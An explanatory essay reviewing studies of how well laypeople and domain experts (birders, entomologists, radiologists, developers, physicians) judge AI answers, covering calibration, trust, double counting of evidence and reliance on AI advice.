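*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people judge a language model's answers on subjects they know little about. In the first experiment, 122 Americans recruited online each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

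The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

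They measured calibration with *expected calibration error* (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |confₘ − accₘ|.

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin and accₘ is the share that were right. Suppose someone rates 100 answers as follows:

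| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 39 (65%) | 25 points |
| 50% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17, so on average this person's confidence is 17 percentage points off. The measure ignores direction, so the person's overconfidence in the first bin and slight underconfidence in the second both increase it.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful expectations. The user in the earlier delegation example is badly wrong about both types of task, but her ECE would be only 0.025. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also reported the AUC, which here is the chance that someone rates a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

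| | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The *calibration gap* is the difference in calibration between people and the model, and the *discrimination gap* is the difference in AUC. On the multiple-choice questions, people were much worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they were overconfident. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was only 0.024, which could easily be due to chance. The discrimination gap was large in all three cases. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities distinguished them much better.

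The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the experiment included unusually many that the models found hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who correctly expected 85% in ordinary use would have looked overconfident by 22 points. This can't explain all of the overconfidence, because PaLM2 did about as well on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and people's calibration was worst for PaLM2.

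A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in an answer the longer its explanation, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly. Readers who don't know the subject may have little choice but to judge an explanation by how detailed it is, because they can't tell whether the details are true.

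In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model (people scored 51% to GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% to PaLM2's 47%). Their doubts were not random, since the model was right on only 39% of the questions where they chose a different answer, but their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time. Sensing that an answer is wrong seems to take less knowledge than finding the right one. Wording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence made people better at spotting wrong answers, but it did not improve their own answers.

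At the end of the study, participants estimated how well they would do on each subject by themselves. Those who expected to get more than half of a subject's questions right were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it. Their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and their ECE was 0.289, compared with 0.292. These differences were not statistically meaningful, and the results for PaLM2 were similar. The finding is correlational and based on self-rated knowledge, so it doesn't show that real knowledge is useless. Few participants were likely to be experts in any of the subjects, so the comparison was mostly between more and less confident laypeople.

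### What people who know the subject do differently

For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They used a screening survey to choose people with a range of backgrounds. Seven knew little about birds, six knew a moderate amount and seven knew a lot. Nearly all trusted the app, and most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten.

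The users who knew little about birds had trouble explaining the basis for their opinion of the app. One said that the app had been perfect so far, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." Another assumed that an app with so many users must be accurate. A third could not notice an error if the bird was out of sight.

People with more knowledge could *detect errors* by identifying the bird themselves. If the app named a bird from its song, they looked for the bird, and if it named one from a photo, they listened for its song. One user compared the bill in their own photo with the bill in the app's reference pictures. Kim and colleagues point out that anyone can make such a comparison, but people who know birds know which features to compare. Four users, all with moderate or high knowledge, said they disregarded identifications they couldn't verify. They presumably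 discarded some correct ones too, but that matters little for a personal list of sightings.

Domain knowledge also helped users judge how hard a case was. One user was more sceptical of the app when the bird was a female warbler or sparrow, because birders themselves struggle to tell small brown birds apart. Another believed the app when it named a common bird but not a very rare one.

Discounting rare sightings makes sense even when an app is accurate. Suppose two species sound alike, one is 50 times as common as the other in the area, and the app identifies each correctly 90% of the time. Out of 510 recordings, 500 will be of the common bird and 10 of the rare one. The app will correctly identify 9 of the 10 rare birds, but it will also mislabel 50 common birds as the rare one. Only 9 of its 59 reports of the rare bird (about 15%) will be right, compared with 450 of its 451 reports of the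 common bird. However, the Merlin app lets users enter their location and the season. If it already allows for how common each species is, a birder who discounts rare sightings again will be too sceptical.

The rule about small brown birds is less well founded. It assumes that what is hard for birders is also hard for the app, which is human projection. Kim and colleagues noticed this but couldn't test it because they had no access to the app's models. Domain knowledge gives people a much more detailed picture of what is hard for humans, but the same things may not be hard for the AI.

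The researchers then described a sick bird that neither the user nor a vet could identify, and asked whether the user would recommend the app. One user reasoned that if two people had failed, the bird must be ambiguous and the app would fail too. Another, who knew a lot about birds, would have used the app to narrow down the possibilities and then checked its answer against scientific sources. A user with a strong background in AI doubted that the developers had trained the app on pictures of sick birds, an objection that an ornithologist without AI literacy might never have thought of.

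Knowing the subject also lets people *compare the AI with their own ability*, which is the comparison they need when deciding whether to delegate a task. When asked what they would use on a game show with money at stake, one moderately knowledgeable user chose the app for identifying birds by their songs, but for pictures preferred to guess the type of bird and search the web by colour. A beginner couldn't have done that, and another user said they didn't know enough about birds to describe one to a search engine.

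People who know a subject can judge an answer by its reasons instead of its style. Explainable AI, the field that tries to show users an AI system's reasons, relies on this ability. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that experts benefit from explanations because they can compare them with their own knowledge. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) conclude from an online experiment that explanations are vital for users with high expertise but may be overrated for users with little.

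In interviews with Kim and colleagues, people described how they check an app. The researchers didn't test whether these checks worked, and they spoke only to people who liked the app enough to keep using it.

### Experts who see the errors first

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) ran an experiment comparing people with and without knowledge of entomology, the study of insects. They recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111. The 55 "experienced" participants were students and practitioners who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The 56 novices were university students, mostly in computing, with little or no knowledge of the subject.

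All participants looked at the same 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. Each photograph came with a name, supposedly given by an AI system, and a coloured overlay that supposedly showed which parts of the picture had led the system to that name. An entomologist on the research team had produced both. The name was right for 19 pictures (47.5%) and wrong for 21. For example, one metalmark butterfly had the label "Brown argus butterfly". About half the participants in each group saw all the correct names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five pictures, all participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

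The order of the errors made no significant difference to the novices' trust, and at the end they overestimated the system's accuracy whichever order they had seen. Both results would make sense if the novices missed many of the errors, since people can't react to the order of errors they don't notice.

The experienced participants' trust depended heavily on whether they saw the correct or the wrong names first. Those who saw the wrong names first had much lower average trust than any other group. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors came. Their average trust was not significantly different from the novices', so the experienced participants were not simply more sceptical.

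Nourani and colleagues interpret this as the effect of first impressions, but average trust is weak evidence for that. Someone who kept a perfect tally would have recorded the following accuracy:

| Pictures seen | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct names first | 100% | 95% | 63% | 47.5% |
| Wrong names first | 0% | 0% | 30% | 47.5% |

Over the eight points at which participants rated their trust, this tally averages about 80% when the correct names come first and 17% in the other order. Even an ideal judge would therefore have reported much higher average trust in the first case.

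Two other results are more convincing. Between the first rating and the last, the tally fell by 52.5 points in one order and rose by a similar amount, 47.5 points, in the other. But the experienced participants lowered their trust sharply when the system got worse and raised it only slightly when it got better. After all 40 pictures, when both groups had seen the same evidence, those who had seen the correct names first still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy. If participants had thought that the system was changing and given more weight to recent pictures, those who saw the correct names last would have given the higher estimates.

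Participants' comments fit this. Of the 27 experienced participants who saw the wrong names first, 11 expressed strong distrust and only 8 said their trust had grown. One noticed that the system got much better towards the end, but found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Of the 28 who saw the wrong names last, 21 said their trust had fallen.

An entomologist can recognize a mistake and judge how bad it is. Confusing two similar butterflies is forgivable, but a mistake no student would make suggests that the system doesn't know the subject at all. It was also sensible to distrust a system that was wrong more than half the time, especially for people who could often name the insect themselves. Their distrust would have become a problem only if the system had improved and they had refused to notice.

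The experiment may exaggerate how gullible novices are. Participants were told to consult the overlay if they didn't recognise the animal, and the entomologist had marked the parts she would have used herself, even on pictures with the wrong name. The novices' main source of help therefore looked competent throughout. They might have been more suspicious of a system that gave worse explanations for its wrong answers, though a language model can also explain wrong answers fluently.

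The researchers controlled the order of the pictures but not who had studied entomology, so the effect of order is experimental but the differences between experienced participants and novices are correlational. Computing students may see AI differently from entomologists for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of insects. Coursework is a more objective indicator of that knowledge than a self-rating, although the researchers didn't test what participants knew.

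### Does lower trust mean better judgement?

Bayer and colleagues found that people with more domain expertise trusted an AI-based decision aid less. The finding is correlational because the researchers could not assign expertise. Similarly, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgement, while novices tend to follow even poor advice.

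Lower trust doesn't show that experts judge an AI more accurately. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Two people each reject 20 of them:

| | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic who rejects at random | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Expert who spots most errors | 16 | 4 | 80 |

A researcher who recorded only how often the sceptic and the expert accepted the assistant's answers would find no difference between them, and the two might also report the same level of trust. But 64 of the answers the sceptic accepts are right, compared with 76 of those the expert accepts. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that reducing people's willingness to rely on AI will prevent some over-reliance, but will also make them rely on it less when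 it is right. People instead need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it.

*The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) came closer to testing whether domain knowledge provides this ability. Its participants, who were not experts, used an AI assistant to invest in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend money directly to each other. Some also had access to knowledge that experts had identified as useful. This group trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong.

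Because the researchers decided who had access to the knowledge, this is evidence that knowledge changes how people use AI, which a comparison between existing experts and novices can't establish. But the people given the knowledge made no better investments overall. One possible reason is that, like Steyvers and colleagues' participants, they could recognise bad advice without knowing what to do instead. Information on a screen is also a poor substitute for years of practice, so the result may understate what real expertise can do. Dikmen's thesis on financial decisions by non-experts, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, criticises existing explanation methods for ignoring users' domain experience.

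### Experienced players with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who could check many of the answers they saw. They organised two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Other people built the 16 AI agents, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

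In one round, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and correctly answered nitrogen. One AI teammate said carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other said nitrogen, with 87%. The team kept its answer, though someone who knew no chemistry might have switched to carbon because of the higher confidence.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answer 59.4% of the time. After discussion, the teams reached 81.7%. They would have reached only 77.6% if they had picked the right answer every time at least one AI teammate offered it and been wrong otherwise. So the players contributed their own knowledge as well as choosing well between the AI answers. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, which probably made the benefit of working together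 larger than usual.

One of the researchers watched recordings of the discussions and noted why teams changed their answers. When teams didn't have two agreeing AI teammates to follow, they mostly relied on their own knowledge, and were then right about 91% of the time. Teams that went by the confidence scores were right about 55% of the time, but that figure is based on only around 11 decisions. Both figures exclude cases where nobody had offered a right answer. They are also correlational, since teams could use their own knowledge only on questions they knew something about, which may have been easier for them.

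Teams that were confident in their first answer were more likely to keep it, whether it was right or wrong. When the first answer was wrong and an AI teammate had the right one, confident teams failed to switch 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. When the first answer was right, confident teams gave it up for a wrong one 1.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% (3 of 34 cases) for unsure teams. How much confidence helps depends on how often confident people are right, and experts can be confidently wrong in systematic ways.

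Gor and colleagues also report that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill players, with a gap of 8% versus 22%. They mention this in a single sentence without defining the gap or the two groups, so the figures can't be compared with the ECE results of Steyvers and colleagues. However, they also found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used AI. Strong teams tended to rely on AI too little and weak teams too much, while teams in the middle had the best balance. Both findings could be true if the 8% and 22% refer to players' confidence in their own answers, which is a different skill from judging someone else's. Neither finding is firm, because there were only nine teams. Both measure skill by players' results, which is better than a self-rating, but both are correlational.

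The tournament only partly supports the idea that knowledgeable people weigh reasons over style. The researchers measured 57 features of the AI explanations and tested which predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. The best predictor of a right answer was GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. This rating alone classified 76% of the answers correctly, compared with about 59% for assuming that every answer was right. The presence of quotation marks (70%, compared with 50% for guessing) and the explanation's similarity to the question (66%) were better predictors of the players' choices. Citing specific clues from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both.

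This looks like an expert version of the length effect, in which people respond to features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. However, quotation marks often surround a clue, which players can sensibly check against the question. One team switched to a correct answer with a lower confidence score because it preferred the citation in the explanation. GPT-4o may also have rated some explanations more highly because it recognised the right answers. If so, the comparison makes the players look worse than they were.

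### Knowing a subject and feeling that one knows it

Researchers often ask people to rate their own expertise because it is quick. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tests whether people accept more advice from an AI that sometimes declines to give any. It draws on research about professionals such as radiologists but studies *perceived* expertise, on the grounds that professionals tend to see themselves as experts. However, many people who see themselves as experts are not professionals, so results for one group may not hold for the other.

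*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) analysed data from 1,256 people who asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or had a code for a name, and wrote in a friendly or a machine-like style. Afterwards, participants rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. They also rated their own knowledge of finance, but the study did not test it.

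The design had only a slight effect on how human the adviser seemed, accounting for 1.6% of the variation. People who perceived the adviser as more human also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust, which reflects warmth and goodwill. But the design had no significant effect on trust, so these correlations don't show that seeming human makes an adviser more trusted. People who liked the adviser may have rated it higher on both.

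People who rated their own knowledge more highly trusted the adviser more, with correlations of 0.11 for trust in its competence and 0.33 for emotional trust. Bayer and colleagues found the opposite, as did Nourani and colleagues when they compared entomologists with novices. People with higher self-ratings also saw the adviser as more human (0.26) and the investment as riskier (0.17). It would be odd for financial knowledge to raise both trust in an adviser and the perceived risk of its advice. A simpler explanation is that some people choose high numbers on every scale, including the one for their own knowledge.

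Reani and colleagues conclude that human-like features have less influence on people with more knowledge. In their statistical model, people who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted its competence more and, through that trust, perceived less risk. Each extra point of perceived humanness went with a reduction in perceived risk, through trust, of 0.093 points on a seven-point scale for people with low self-rated knowledge of finance and 0.060 for people with high self-rated knowledge. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Apart from trust, perceived humanness went with *higher* perceived risk among people who thought they knew a lot about finance, but the researchers' regression found no significant difference in this association between people with more and less self-rated knowledge. These results are correlational, and the study didn't measure whether the adviser's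 recommendations were good, so it can't show whose view of the risk was more accurate.

To separate the effect of knowledge from that of self-rating, researchers would have to test participants on the subject, ask them to rate their own knowledge, and then have them judge AI answers known to be right or wrong. They could then compare people who scored the same on the test but rated themselves differently. Nourani and colleagues recorded both coursework and self-rated familiarity with insects, but their two groups differed so much on both that the effects can't be separated.

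## When do experts misjudge AI in their own field?

Professionals can underestimate or overestimate AI even in the field they practise every day. Radiologists have given accurate AI predictions too little weight, while software developers have believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

### Radiologists who had accurate AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists read some X-rays without further information, and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that uses only the X-ray to estimate the probability of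 each abnormality. For each patient, the radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the participants' readings reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

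When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But they became no more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

Opposing effects cancelled out in the average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, but made those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the results, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for the hospital.

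### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. It uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

A Bayesian radiologist would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d), and would count only what the AI adds to her own reading. The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came from the same X-ray.

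Suppose 20% of patients like this one have a disease, which makes the odds 1 to 4. The radiologist notices a shadow that appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. The shadow is four times as likely if the patient is ill, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The AI then flags the disease, and its flag, taken alone, is also four times as likely if the patient is ill.

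If the AI flagged the disease only because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If it found an equally strong, independent sign that she had missed, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who always treats the flag as independent will say 80% in both cases, and if she also gives it a weight of only 0.26, she will say 59% in both:

| What the AI reacted to | Correct probability | Counts the flag as independent, full weight | Counts the flag as independent, weight 0.26 |
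|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| A sign she had missed | 80% | 80% | 59% |

The radiologist who gives the AI's advice little weight still relies on it too much in the first case and too little in the second. Telling her to trust the AI more would help in the second case but do more harm in the first.

Double counting can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks a disease with a 20% base rate is 50% likely, while an AI predicts 30% from the same shadow. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is above the base rate. But since the prediction already takes the shadow into account, it may be a reason to lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although under the study's Bayesian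 benchmark they would have lowered them.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this harm, because someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and so benefits from the AI. The researchers also sorted the readings by whether double counting should lead to a better or worse judgement. The AI reduced radiologists' average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1 where double counting should still leave them better off, and increased it by 0.042 where double counting should mislead them. The average error across all readings was 0.22. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, but double counting fits the results better than the alternatives they tested.

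They conclude that most cases are best left either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with AI help.

### Does experience predict who benefits?

AI help improved the average accuracy of 48% of the radiologists. Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict who would benefit, using data on 140 radiologists from the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without AI was a reliable predictor, even though a senior radiologist might be better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

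Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Martin (2026), in which people who had a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from AI. A mediocre radiologist who knows how often she is wrong may therefore use AI better than an excellent one who overestimates her accuracy.

### Forecasters and consultants

Professional forecasters with domain expertise were also less receptive to algorithmic advice than laypeople, which made them less accurate (Logg and colleagues, 2019, cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*).

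Advice can be worth using even when the adviser is no better than the expert. Suppose a forecaster and an algorithm both typically miss by 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their forecasts will typically miss by only 7.1 points, because the errors partly cancel. If the forecaster gives the algorithm a weight of just 10% because it is no better than she is, she will typically miss by 9.1 points and lose most of the benefit of averaging.

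Averaging an expert's estimate with an algorithm's helps much less if both rely on the same data. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical miss only to 9.5 points. An expert therefore needs to know both how accurate the algorithm is and how much its errors overlap with her own.

Consultants have made the opposite mistake. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive overall when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model's ability. Human projection could be one reason for such misjudgements. Later models may well handle tasks that GPT-4 could not, but consultants will then need to learn the new limits.

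### Developers who thought AI made them faster

The best-known example of experts overestimating AI's benefits is a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

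Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). At those rates, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, and the developers would think it had taken about 80.

These developers could judge the code, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. The people who solved word puzzles with a sham AI couldn't make that comparison either.

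The 19% slowdown describes the tools of early 2025, and METR's later results point the other way. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. It published these estimates in February 2026:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
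| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks it likely that AI speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before. It considers the new figures a poor guide to the size of the increase, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

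Such choices can hide a large benefit. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If she submits only the nine short tasks, the experiment will show a saving of 4%, although AI would save her about 49% across all ten. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected, which limits the bias, but the missing developers and tasks may be the ones AI helps most.

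It is therefore unclear whether developers still overestimate AI, though their expectations seem to be somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. These estimates may also be too low because they come from the same incomplete set of tasks. Some developers report very large speedups, but METR's first trial is a good reason not to take such reports at face value.

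### Why experts discount good advice

Overconfidence is one likely cause. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reviews earlier research and identifies experts' confidence in their own competence as the main reason they resist advice. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Martin's finding about calibration also fits. But overconfidence alone would not make radiologists count the same X-ray twice, so it explains at most part of what Agarwal and colleagues found.

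Experts may also judge a whole system by one conspicuous mistake, as the entomologists' first impressions suggested. Dreyfuss and Raux compare this to concluding that a non-native speaker is poorly educated because they made a basic grammar mistake. The mistake would be good evidence of poor education in a native speaker, but it is weak evidence in someone who learned the language later. Their experiments tested laypeople, so it remains uncertain how strongly professionals react this way.

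They also show mathematically that people who judge what is difficult for an improving AI by what is difficult for humans can be slow to adopt it and then use it too widely. A profession that dismissed AI for making elementary mistakes could therefore later trust it with tasks on which it still makes them.

Weighing advice also takes effort. In the experiment on an AI that sometimes declines to advise, people made a series of personal finance decisions and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Participants who considered themselves financial experts accepted less of the advice over time, even though it was always sound. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing a recommendation with one's own view. They also cite a similar finding from a field study, in which doctors in two of three radiology departments stopped taking the AI's output into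 account because reconciling it with their own judgement was so demanding.

Professional self-interest is harder to test. A radiologist might resist a tool that could replace her, without admitting it even to herself. However, Agarwal and colleagues' participants moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. This counts against outright hostility, though people may be polite about a tool when the researchers studying it ask for their opinion.

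Experts' own interests can also lead them to favour AI. One of METR's original developers hesitated to join the second experiment, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Pleasant work may feel faster than it is, which could be one reason developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, although METR did not test this.

### When is it reasonable to discount an AI?

Experts often know things that the AI doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. CheXpert sees only the image, so a radiologist who has read the patient's notes may have good reason to disagree with it. The experiment confirmed that radiologists had useful information of their own. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities, on average,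 when the specialists had found the abnormality.

But this doesn't justify all of their discounting. The Bayesian benchmark includes the radiologist's own reading, so it already allows for what she knows and the AI doesn't. Even assuming that radiologists correctly handled the overlap with the AI, the researchers estimated the weight on its evidence at 0.53, about half of what it should be. Radiologists with access to the clinical history also stayed about as close to the AI's predictions as those without it. If knowledge of the history had been their reason for discounting the AI, one would expect those with access to stay further from its predictions.

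Liability is another possible reason. A doctor who could be sued for missing a cancer may order a scan even when the AI's estimate of the probability of cancer is low. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, she should order one whenever the probability is above 10%. She could fully accept an AI estimate of 12% and still order the scan. An observer who sees only her decision will think she ignored the AI.

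Agarwal and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they asked for a probability as well as a recommendation. Liability is a reason to act on a lower probability, but it doesn't make the disease more likely. It might still affect the probabilities doctors report, for example if they never dare to lower one once they suspect disease. The researchers tested a rule of this kind, in which radiologists report whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's. The rule fitted the data less well than their main model, and it can't explain why radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

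Researchers can test whether an expert uses an AI well by recording her judgement of the same case with and without its advice, then checking whether she was right more often than the AI when she overrode it. They can also vary what she knows to see whether private information explains her disagreement, and ask separately for her beliefs and decisions to see whether the consequences of a mistake explain it. Logg and colleagues' forecasters fail the simplest test, accuracy, because discounting the algorithm made their forecasts worse.

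### When the AI is the better judge

Discounting the AI does little harm if it is only slightly better than the expert, but much more if it is far better, as it was in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

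All the cases were simulated. The 304 hardest came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusual and confusing cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the method, describes how a language model held the details of each case and revealed them only when the doctor or AI asked.

On these very hard cases, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

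Suppose a physician sees the AI's diagnosis, rejects some share of its diagnoses at random and relies on her own judgement for those cases. The table shows how often the final diagnosis would be right, compared with an imaginary AI that is only slightly better than she is:

| Share of AI diagnoses rejected | Imaginary AI (40%), hard cases | MAI-DxO (83%), hard cases | MAI-DxO (80%), emergency cases |
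|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 83% | 80% |
| A quarter | 39% | 71% | 72% |
| Half | 38% | 60% | 64% |
| All | 36% | 36% | 47% |

With the imaginary AI, rejecting half of the diagnoses costs two percentage points. With MAI-DxO it costs more than 23 on the hard cases.

Real physicians wouldn't reject diagnoses at random, but even good judgement might not improve on the AI's results. Out of 100 hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong. Suppose a physician judges its diagnoses well, rejecting 12 of those 17 and only 8 of the 83 correct ones. She keeps 75 correct diagnoses and has 20 cases left to solve. If she solves 36% of them, she adds about 7 and ends up with 82, slightly fewer than the 83 she would have had by accepting every diagnosis. To benefit from spotting the AI's errors, she would have to solve more of the cases she rejects or have someone to refer them to. Experts who supervise AI agents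 face a similar problem.

Even if the physicians had solved every hard case that the AI missed, the AI would still have been right in 79% of the cases that only one of the two solved. A physician who disagrees with such a system therefore needs a specific reason, such as a symptom missing from its input.

These calculations assume that the scores would carry over to real practice, which the study can't show. EconoTimes says Microsoft compared the AI with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists. Reuters describes the participants as general physicians, who would often refer such unusual cases to someone else. The physician also can't examine the patient in a simulation, so she may lack some of the private information that would justify overriding the AI.

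Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an AI model outperformed two experienced physicians overall at diagnosing patients from real emergency records at Beth Israel, a hospital in Boston. The researchers compared diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, and the AI had only the health records available at the time. This makes it less likely that the AI's advantage came only from using simulated cases. But the AI and the doctors worked separately, so the study does not show how well doctors would have used the AI's advice. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at the same hospital and compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently.

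## What happens when AI is evaluated by people's judgements?

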